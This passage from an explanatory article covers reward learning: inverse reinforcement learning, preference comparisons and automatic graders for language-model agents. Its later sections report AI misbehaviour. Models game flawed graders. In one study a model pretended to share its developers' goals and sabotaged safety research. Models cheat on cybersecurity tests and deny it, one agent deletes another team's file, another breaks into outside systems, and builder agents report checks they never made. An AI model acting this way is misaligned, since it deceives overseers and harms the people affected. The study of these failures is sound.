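| Imitation only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Imitation accounted for nearly all the gain. The extra improvement from reinforcement learning could be due to chance on the hard tasks and was barely detectable on the unfamiliar ones.

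Sagtani and Garg suggest a reason. Their algorithm makes eight attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight score 0.75, none is above average, so the model learns nothing. After imitation, the model tended to make the same mistake every time. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks it hadn't mastered, its three test attempts all got the same score.

The experiment used one model and one training run, and its demonstrations contained no errors, which strongly favours imitation. Its reinforcement learning stage comprised fewer than 8,000 attempts, compared with 1.3 million episodes for the Minecraft agent. The Minecraft agent also started by copying players who mostly weren't trying to make a diamond pickaxe, so it had much more left to learn. A designer who can get good demonstrations of the exact task should probably collect those first, then check whether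 the copied policy's results vary between attempts before adding reinforcement learning.

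## Inferring a reward from demonstrations and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. An ordinary planning or learning algorithm then finds a policy for that reward. For example, a taxi driver's recorded trips could be used to estimate how the driver weighs travel time against awkward turns. If a bridge closes, a program could use that estimate to plan a detour, while a policy that copies the recorded trips would be little help. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the inverse reinforcement learning problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

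### Matching the demonstrator's averages

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They gave their program three inputs:

- an environment without a reward, in this case a map of over 300,000 road segments and the possible moves between them;
- demonstrations, in this case about 13,000 trips by 25 drivers;
- features, which were 22 counts for each route, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns.

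The reward for a route is θ·f, a weighted sum of its feature counts f. The program has to find the weights θ.

Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier proposed matching the demonstrator's average feature counts:

Σ P(route) × f(route) = average f in the demonstrations

If the learner and the drivers average the same number of hard turns and the same miles of motorway, they earn the same average reward under any set of weights. The learner therefore does as well as the drivers under the drivers' own weights, even if it never learns what those weights are.

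There are usually many ways to match the averages. An average of 1.4 hard turns could come from taking a one-turn route 80% of the time and a three-turn route 20% of the time, or from a 30–70 split between routes with no turns and two. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages. On a road network where every move succeeds, it has the form

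P(route) = exp(θ·f(route)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of the same exponential over all routes. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and better routes are exponentially more likely.

Suppose there are only two routes, with one and three hard turns, and drivers take the first 80% of the time. The program finds the weight for a hard turn as follows:

1. It starts with a weight of 0, which makes the routes equally likely and predicts an average of 2 turns.
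2. It subtracts this prediction from the drivers' average of 1.4. The result is −0.6, so it lowers the weight.
3. It repeats this until the averages match, at a weight of about −0.69.

The weight also applies to roads with no recorded trips. The model predicts that drivers choosing between a route with no hard turns and one with four will take the first 94% of the time.

On 7,403 trips kept out of training, the model's most likely route shared an average of 79% of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72%, so the drivers mostly wanted to save time, and the other features improved the predictions modestly.

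Adding up all possible routes is impractical for a robot with continuous movements. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial alternative. One network learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's, while the agent learns to produce actions that the network misclassifies as the expert's. Designers can then extract a reward from the network. The agent has to practise in the environment, but designers don't have to write down the transition rule.

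### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

If every action earns 0, every policy is optimal, so an all-zero reward is consistent with any expert's behavior. The maximum-entropy model avoids this answer because, with all weights at 0, it would predict that drivers pick routes at random. Other ambiguities remain even with unlimited demonstrations.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed that only two kinds of change to the reward leave the behaviour the same if the demonstrator behaves as the maximum-entropy model assumes. These are potential-based shaping and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

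Suppose a delivery robot can cross an icy yard, where it slips half the time, or take a detour worth 3. The table shows three rewards for crossing that all fit the same demonstrations.

| Reward if it stays upright | Reward if it slips | Average with 50% slips | Average with 10% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −96 | 100 | 2 | −76.4 |

While the yard is icy, the ambiguity is harmless because the robot should take the detour under all three rewards. Once someone spreads grit and the chance of slipping drops to 10%, a robot with the first reward would cross the yard, but a robot with either of the others would still take the detour. A robot with the third reward would also prefer icier yards.

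Changing the discount factor can cause similar trouble. Suppose the inferred reward for the five-cell corridor includes shaping with a potential of 1,000 everywhere except the goal, where it is 0. With the original discount factor of 0.99, walking to the goal returns about −990 and pacing forever returns −1,000, so walking is still better by 9.7. If a designer reuses this reward with a discount factor of 0.9, walking returns about −749 and pacing returns −100, so the robot will avoid the goal.

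Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a tiny change in the transition rule or the discount factor can make an inferred reward as wrong as possible. This is a worst case, and a learning algorithm that favours simple rewards is unlikely to pick −96 and 100. Designers can also rule out such rewards by making the reward depend only on the state and action, not on the outcome, but this is safe only if the true reward has that form.

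Another remedy is to watch the expert in a second environment. Demonstrations on the gritted yard would distinguish the three rewards in the table, because crossing there is worth a different amount under each. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to resolve the ambiguity. It presents algorithms that choose which environments to show the expert, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need. This helps most when changing the environment is easier than collecting another demonstration.

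### Separating goals from mistakes

More environments do not help if nobody knows how well the expert pursues their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a planner. The planner, which includes all the person's biases, turns the reward into behaviour, and observers see only that behaviour.

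Consider a chess player who wins most games but sometimes blunders. At least four explanations predict exactly the same moves:

- The player wants to win and makes certain mistakes.
- The player wants to lose and is very bad at it, so the strong moves are the mistakes.
- The player wants nothing and makes these moves out of habit.
- The player wants to make precisely these moves, and always succeeds.

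Watching more games cannot decide between them, because they agree about every position. Scientists often choose between such explanations by preferring the simplest, so Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would work here. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The argument has four steps:

1. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
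2. A few lines of code can turn a description of the behaviour into "wants nothing" or "wants precisely this", so both are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner takes very little code, so "wants to lose" is about as simple as "wants to win".
4. A sensible explanation has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It is therefore probably more complex than the explanations in step 2.

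The fourth step is a conjecture, and the others assume a reasonable programming language. But the third step is hard to reject, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite.

Despite this result, there is still hope of inferring what people want, since people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the player who wants to lose, but a designer needs further assumptions to rule out the player who wants exactly these moves.

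### Assumptions about how people err

Most methods assume that people are noisily rational. In the simplest version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If one of two options is worth 1 more than the other, a person picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 88% when β is 2.

If the designer assumes a β of 1 and the truth is 2, a person who chooses correctly 88% of the time leads the program to infer a gap of 2 instead of 1. All the gaps double, but the ranking stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only error this model can tolerate if the inferred reward must rank every policy correctly. If the reward only has to lead to the right optimal policy, the demonstrator need only take the best action more often than any other in each situation. A model that assumes perfect behaviour cannot tolerate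 any error.

People's mistakes are often systematic. Someone who means to leave a party at eleven may keep staying for one more drink until two. A program that treats mistakes as random noise will infer that the person wanted to stay that late. Researchers have therefore built models of particular biases, such as excessive impatience and aversion to risk. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of the person caused large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model caused smaller ones. These results are more encouraging than their worst-case theorems. They also cite an attempt to learn people's biases from data, which ran into significant practical difficulties.

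Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. In this approach, the person and the robot are partners in a game, and both try to maximise the person's reward. This gives the person a reason to teach, for instance by walking conspicuously around a rug the robot should avoid. But the robot still needs a model of how people teach, so the designer has to make assumptions about teaching instead.

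The designer can also reduce ambiguity about the reward by asking for another kind of feedback. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of feedback does this if each contains information that the other lacks. Comparisons are especially useful for tasks that people can judge but not perform, such as controlling a robot with a body very unlike their own.

### From comparisons to a reward

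Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons, mostly on small problems or with hand-written features. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the method work for agents that use deep neural networks. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward network gives each step of each clip a number, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the totals into a probability:

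P(person prefers A) = exp(total for A) / (exp(total for A) + exp(total for B))

The loss for a comparison is the negative log of the probability that the network assigned to the person's choice. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

Suppose the network assigns rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 to the steps of clip A, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the steps of clip B. The totals are 2 and 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training slightly widens the gap between the totals. Picking B gives a loss of 1.31, and training narrows the gap more strongly. If people chose A in nine out of ten such comparisons, the gap would settle at about 2.2.

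People's inconsistency is informative. If everyone always preferred A to B and B to C, the program would learn the order of the clips but not how much better one is than another, which matters when an agent has to weigh risks. The program can estimate these differences from how often people disagree, but only if their mistakes follow the formula.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a tired viewer can press the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better. For a pair of clips with a gap of 10 in total predicted reward, this assumption reduces the loss from one such mistake from about 10 to about 3.

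While the agent practises on the current predicted reward, viewers compare clips of its recent behaviour and the reward network trains on all the comparisons so far. The program usually picks pairs of clips for which the predictions of three separately trained reward networks differ, though on some tasks this worked worse than picking at random.

Agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in most of eight simulated robot tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. Viewers took three to five seconds per comparison, or between 30 minutes and five hours per task. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, although nobody had written a reward function for a backflip. The results with human viewers come from one run per task,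 so they are better evidence that the method can work than of how reliably it works.

The method needed few changes for language models. A person compares two answers to the same prompt, the reward model gives each answer a score, and the same formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Developers first used the method to improve summaries and to make assistants more helpful and less harmful. Yu and colleagues list several newer methods in which another AI model makes the comparisons, which saves people's time. For tasks such as coding, developers also use programs and written rubrics as graders.

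### When the agent outruns the comparisons

A learned reward is a proxy, so an agent can exploit its errors. Researchers call it over-optimisation when further training raises the predicted reward but makes the behaviour worse. Suppose people compare answers of 50 to 300 words and usually prefer the longer one. The reward model may learn that longer is better, and a language model trained on it for long enough may write 3,000 words. No comparison included an answer of that length, so nothing in the data corrects the mistake.

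*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence of this in language models. In one study, a language model trained for too long learned to exploit its reward model. In another, the reward model became worse at predicting people's choices between answers as its scores for those answers rose. Training pushes a language model towards high-scoring answers, so training relies on the reward model most where the reward model is least accurate.

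New comparisons collected during training can correct such errors. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. As with hand-written rewards, designers can also stop training early or penalise the agent for moving far from its starting policy.

### Learned rewards that cannot train a new agent

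An agent can behave well even if its learned reward is wrong. McKinney and colleagues tested learned rewards by freezing them and using them to train a new agent from scratch. In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged body learns to run. They varied how much the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the original agent ran better, but new agents trained on its reward ran worse.

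The clips used for the comparisons may explain this. When the original agent practised for eight million steps in total, nearly all the clips showed good running. When it practised for one million, they ranged from bad to good. A reward network trained mostly on clips of good running may give poor guidance to a new agent that can barely move. The original agent avoided this problem because the reward network was trained alongside it, and early comparisons covered the agent's own early attempts.

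In a smaller test, the agent had to stay in one of two rooms. The original agents rarely visited the other room, so the comparisons contained little information about it. As a result, single reward networks sometimes gave places there very high rewards by accident, and some new agents went to those places and earned almost none of the true reward. Averaging five networks lowered these accidental rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original.

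These experiments used simple tasks and a program instead of human viewers. In the small environments, giving the original agent more practice did not clearly make relearning worse. The experiments still show that designers who want to reuse a reward, for a better algorithm or a different robot, should train a new agent on it first. Designers who need only the original policy can discard the reward and avoid the problem.

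### What people still choose

Designers no longer have to set the weights, but they still have to decide what the reward can depend on. Ziebart and colleagues' program could not have learned that drivers like a view of the river, because none of its 22 features measured scenery. With a neural network, designers don't have to list features, but the network's inputs still limit what the reward can depend on. In the Atari experiments, the reward network received only the last four frames, so it could not reward an agent for returning to where it had been a minute earlier.

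The designer also chooses a model of the person. Christiano and colleagues add up the rewards in a clip without discounting, which assumes that viewers do not care when something happens within the clip. They also assume that viewers answer at random 10% of the time.

Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor torques from the simulated robots' standard rewards, because viewers cannot see torque in a video. They also stopped ending episodes when a robot fell over, because the ending would have given the agent information about the goal. Longer clips were each more informative but took viewers more time to judge, so the clip length was a compromise.

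Even the written instructions affected the result. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the researchers asked viewers to prefer clips in which it was standing upright. Agents trained on these comparisons did significantly better than agents trained on comparisons generated from the true reward. The designers had shaped the reward through their instructions to viewers instead of through code.

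## Tasks and automatic graders for language-model agents

A person can compare two short answers in seconds, but checking a large code change or a financial model can take hours. For tasks whose results software can check, designers replace the learned reward with an automatic grader. Many papers call the grader a verifier and the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Designers no longer need to collect human comparisons, but they have to build thousands of tasks, and the agent learns to produce whatever the graders accept.

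### A prompt, a working setting and a grader

Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in early 2026, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the start-ups that sell them training tasks. A task consists of a prompt that states the goal and a grader that scores the model's attempt. The model works in a setting such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program. The industry often calls this setting the environment, though the traditional meaning of that word also includes the rewards.

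Graders commonly take one of three forms:

- Tests run the agent's work. If the task is to fix a bug, the grader runs the repository's tests on the repaired code.
- A state check looks at what changed. If the task is to send three payment requests, the grader looks for them in the payment app's records.
- A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "the slides include a revenue chart", which a language model applies to the finished work.

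Coding tasks are plentiful because programmers have already written both the problems and the tests. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe how one public collection, SWE-rebench, extracts them from the website GitHub:

1. The program starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 repositories.
2. It keeps changes that solved a clearly described problem and also added or modified tests.
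3. A language model works out how to install each repository.
4. The program runs the tests before and after the programmer's fix. At least one test must fail before the fix, all of those must pass after it, and no other test may break.

Only 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5%, remain. Developers can produce more by having a language model insert bugs into working code. The last step proves only that the grader rejects the broken code and accepts one good solution. The grader may still reject other good solutions or accept other bad ones.

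### Neither impossible nor trivial

Like the algorithm in Sagtani and Garg's experiment, the popular training algorithm GRPO compares a model's attempts at the same task. It gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With 64 attempts, each scored 0 or 1, the advantages are:

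| Successes out of 64 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 7.9 | −0.13 |
| 32 | 1 | −1 |
| 63 | 0.13 | −7.9 |
| 64 | 0 | – |

A single success among failures has a large effect, with an advantage of 7.9. Some versions of the algorithm don't divide by the standard deviation, which reduces that advantage to 0.98. In either version, if all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

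Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 73% in a group of 64 attempts but only 15% in a group of eight. Developers can therefore use harder tasks if they run more attempts at each one.

The right task difficulty changes during training. One interviewee described a mixture of tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, in which the tasks at 0% become learnable later. Developers may drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A success rate of zero can also mean that the task is broken. A second person can rule this out by trying to solve the task without seeing the answer.

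### What tasks cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees and the other sources they cite gave these prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | Mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | Up to about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

One replica of a program can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads the cost of building it. Contracts for this kind of training material often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on it in a year.

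The computing used to train on a task can cost more than the task. Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each one. Its paper *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that paying much less than $500 per task is a false economy. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound if cheap tasks are worse. Suppose one supplier charges $200 per task and half its tasks are defective, while another charges $1,500 and all its tasks work. Including computing, each working task costs $5,200 from the first supplier and $3,900 from the second.

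Figures from later in 2026 show how fast spending has grown, but not what a single task costs. *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, 2026) reports that annualised revenue at Snorkel AI, which sells datasets and training environments, rose from about $20 million to over $350 million in a year. The article also cites an estimate that each leading AI developer spends about $1 billion a year on human training data. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the training company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data for building practice environments. Plato pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations.

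Barber and Denain's interviewees found it fairly easy to hire experts but hard to manage them and check their work, including whether they had simply asked a language model to write the task. More money therefore does not automatically buy better tasks. The interviewees' most consistent demand was that an agent should score highly only if it had really done the task. Building a grader that meets this standard takes many rounds of testing and repair.

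### Side effects that graders miss

An agent should make the requested change and leave everything else alone. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether graders check both. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated everyday apps, and in WorkArena, they use business software through a browser. The audit had four steps:

1. Replay a correct solution to the task.
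2. Replay it with one planted error, such as a missing step, a wrong value or a change nobody requested.
3. Inspect the saved records with separate code to see what the error did.
4. Run the official grader.

The graders were good at catching missing or wrong work. AppWorld's graders rejected all 168 runs with such errors. WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93, and the nine they accepted were harmless because the value the agent failed to enter was already the default.

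Unrequested changes passed the graders more easily. Abrich repeated the final action in 48 AppWorld tasks. In six of them, the repetition created an unwanted duplicate, such as a second payment request to the same person, and the run still passed. Another 33 runs passed, but the repetition apparently changed nothing in those. In WorkArena, all 36 valid runs that filled in an extra form field passed when the grader checked the form once, after submission. Another 48 planned comparisons produced no usable result.

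Abrich chose the errors after reading the graders' code, so these counts prove that the gaps exist but don't measure how common they are. At least three published training methods use a set of tasks that includes the payment task, and all three would give full reward to the duplicate request. This wouldn't discourage an agent that already sends duplicates, though it wouldn't teach an agent to send them either, since a single request scores just as well. A simple repair, checking the number of new records, rejected all six duplicates and still accepted every correct run.

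### Wrong passes and wrong fails

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors and finds that the typical error depends on what the grader checks and who built it.

When programs that compare a mathematical answer with an answer key make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers, for example because the key has "1/2" and the model wrote "0.5". In one audit, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of equivalent rewrites of correct answers. In another, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

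Software tests are more likely to pass wrong work. An automated attacker found incorrect fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 coding tasks. Experts had already reviewed this set with unusual care. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that 93 developers screened 1,699 candidate tasks, flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, and discarded 68.3% overall. The 500 tasks came from the remainder. A year later, researchers found that 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong fixes. The attacker's rate is much higher, probably because it searched for gaps in the tests that ordinary attempts rarely hit.

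Adding tests to a grader can make it reject correct solutions. When language models wrote tests to fill gaps in existing ones, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Even a perfect checker can't correct a badly stated task. The proof checker Lean guarantees that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but a person or program has to translate the intended problem into that statement. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems with 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

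### Grading with rubrics

Language models used as graders tend to be lenient. On one set of mathematics problems, a model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none.

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain language-model judge with a stricter grader on 450 hand-labelled attempts at tasks on a simulated smartphone with apps such as email and a calendar. The stricter grader checks every action that changes something against a list of required actions. It requires exact matches for fixed details, such as identification numbers, and uses a language model only for flexible ones, such as the wording of a message.

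| Measure | Model judge | Stricter grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 72% | 98% |
| Share of passed attempts that were correct | 53% | 99% |
| Share of correct attempts that passed | 83% | 95% |

Nearly half of the attempts that the model judge passed were failures, and training with this judge would have rewarded them. For the stricter grader, people have to write out the required actions for each task, which is practical for calendar entries but not for a presentation that could be good in many different ways.

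Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, built a test for graders of open-ended work from 24 investment-banking tasks. Each task has a rubric of 67 to 128 yes-or-no criteria, for a total of 2,464. Two bankers independently judged every criterion and agreed 92.1% of the time, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The agents had met 66% of the criteria, so a grader could have matched that accuracy by always answering "met". Dücker and colleagues therefore scored graders on how well they identified the unmet criteria, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

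They tested three existing graders and one of their own, Gandalf. One of the existing graders reads only the record of the agent's actions, and another reads text extracted from the finished files. Gandalf is itself an agent, which decides what to check and can open the spreadsheets and slides but not alter them. With the same inexpensive model, it scored 0.864, and the best configuration of an existing grader scored 0.852 at five times the cost. The difference in accuracy is small, so the saving is the clearer benefit. On a second set of office tasks, Gandalf again did best, while the existing grader that had come close on the banking tasks fell behind. A developer therefore can't assume that a rubric grader will remain accurate in a new setting.

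### When random errors are harmless

Suppose a grader makes random mistakes, passing 10% of failed attempts and failing 20% of successful ones. Successful attempts then score 0.8 on average and failed ones 0.1. Comparing attempts within a group removes the 0.1 that both receive, which leaves a difference of 0.7 instead of 1. In general, the difference is

J = 1 − (share of failed attempts that pass) − (share of successful attempts that fail)

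As long as J is positive, training still favours success, though more slowly. When J is 0, the scores contain no information, and when it is negative, training favours failure.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, making J equal to 0.2. A Qwen model still improved its score on a mathematics test from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. With half of the rewards flipped, J was 0 and the model didn't learn.

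Random errors did more harm in other experiments. A Llama model's performance collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, even though J was 0.4. In a study with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving far from the starting model, random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Wrong passes also did more damage than wrong fails. On a coding test, training with correct rewards led to a score of 20.8. With a grader whose J was 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most of the errors were wrong fails and 14.6 when most were wrong passes. Random error is therefore close to harmless only if J is well above zero, training can run longer to compensate, and the model and training settings tolerate noise.

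### Why systematic wrong passes are dangerous

If a grader's mistakes follow a pattern, the model can learn it. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks, and the grader also passes any answer that contains a certain phrase. At first, the phrase appears in 2% of answers, so only about 1% of answers pass wrongly, and the grader looks excellent in a test. But an answer with the phrase always scores 1, while other answers average 0.5. If each update raises the odds of using the phrase by 10%, more than 99% of answers will contain it after 100 updates.

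Egashira and colleagues, whose study Gupta and Joshi review, produced this effect deliberately. They trained models on arithmetic problems with a grader that wrongly passed any answer containing a particular word. True accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When a different feature triggered the flaw, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A third trigger worked only half the time, and the model didn't exploit it because the advantage was too small.

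Models also find grader flaws that nobody planted. In one study of a language-model judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the same stock phrase. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

A systematic flaw does no such damage if the model never learns to exploit it. In one experiment, the software tests used in training let some bad programs pass. This raised the model's training score by about 8 points, but its performance on separate tests barely changed. Apparently, the bad programs passed by luck, and the model never learned to write programs that exploited the flaw. Graders that systematically reject correct answers can also distort behaviour. A model whose grader rejected answers in English learned to answer in Chinese.

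Rubrics have the same problems. When a weak judge graded medical answers during training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Even so, judges who compared the answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts, so the rubric itself must have omitted something important.

In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a trusted grader at every tenth update turned a permanent stall into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using one at every second update. Training the judge on the answers that fooled it also prevented the collapses, and cut the average number of answers it wrongly passed in a training run from 655 to 42. A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

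Most of this evidence comes from short mathematics problems, and 44 of the 46 training studies used a model from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi found audits of graders but no training studies for agents that do long tasks in realistic software. The same mechanism should apply to these agents, but nobody knows how often they would find the flaws in their graders.

### From cheating a grader to other misbehaviour

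A model can learn to cheat from another model. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, six models first learned from recorded solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. During reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 updates, and their true performance collapsed. Checking the recordings with a correct grader and removing those that contained cheating prevented this.

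A model that learns to cheat graders can also start to misbehave in unrelated ways. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat graders, then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it pretended to share its developers' goals, cooperated with malicious requests and tried to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

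In one remedy, called inoculation prompting, the researchers changed the training prompt to tell the model that exploiting the grader was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its misbehaviour elsewhere largely disappeared. A plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to break rules more generally, while permitted cheating does not. Preventing the cheating and using more varied safety training also worked. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and selected vulnerable tasks, the study shows that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in normal training. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes a second Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training again went on to more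 serious misbehaviour.

### How often finished models cheat

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 settings and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was using.

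| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to the choice of scenarios, but small gaps are weaker evidence of a difference between models. Each scenario counts for 4 percentage points, so a single scenario in which one model always cheated and the other never did could explain the difference between 4.1% and 8.0%.

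Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges and checked every run. On average, models passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% honestly. They cheated by, for example, looking up published solutions or finding the answers in the test's own files. Explicit rules and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some versions of the instructions made four of the models cheat more. The UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a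 cybersecurity evaluation.

These tests measure what a finished model does, which is only indirect evidence about the graders that trained it. A model may rarely cheat because its training graders were sound, because it never found the flaws in them, or because later safety training suppressed cheating it had learned under flawed graders. A cheating test may also not count accidental errors that a grader wrongly passed, such as a duplicate payment request.

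To measure a training grader's error rate directly, developers would have to compare its grades with those of a more reliable judge on attempts the model made at the beginning and end of training. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report error rates measured this way.

### Tasks and graders built by AI

Preparing one application for training can take experts weeks. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) used AI agents to prepare 200 applications, ranging from medical imaging to accounting. One agent installs the software, finds realistic data and writes the setup scripts. When it worked alone, it often stopped early, used placeholder data or reported checks that it hadn't made. The first agent must therefore submit evidence, such as screenshots and logs, which a second agent compares with a checklist.

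Next, a strong model writes and tries out a few tasks for each application. A cheaper model then uses these as examples to write many more, for a total of over 10,000. The grader is a model that reads images as well as text and scores each task in parts. It also receives facts that the agent doesn't have, such as the true position of a tumour in a scan, so it doesn't have to solve the task itself.

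The builder and the auditor are both Claude Opus models with different instructions and tools, so they may overlook the same faults. Aggarwal and colleagues showed that the tasks can be useful for training. A small model improved as it trained on more applications, and it could also handle software it hadn't seen. But it learned by copying a stronger model's successful runs. Reinforcement learning would depend much more on the graders being accurate, because it would reinforce any trick that raised the model's score.

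Agents can waste a great deal of training on AI-generated environments that have not been checked. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, examined 500 AI-generated websites for training agents and found an average of 12.4 defects per site, such as broken links and prices that differed between pages. Only 48.6% of the tasks were possible. Their system checks links and records with ordinary code, uses language models to look for subtler contradictions, and repairs the defects it finds. This raised the share of possible tasks to 94.8%. A possible task can still have a bad grader, since a solution that satisfies the grader may not follow the instructions.

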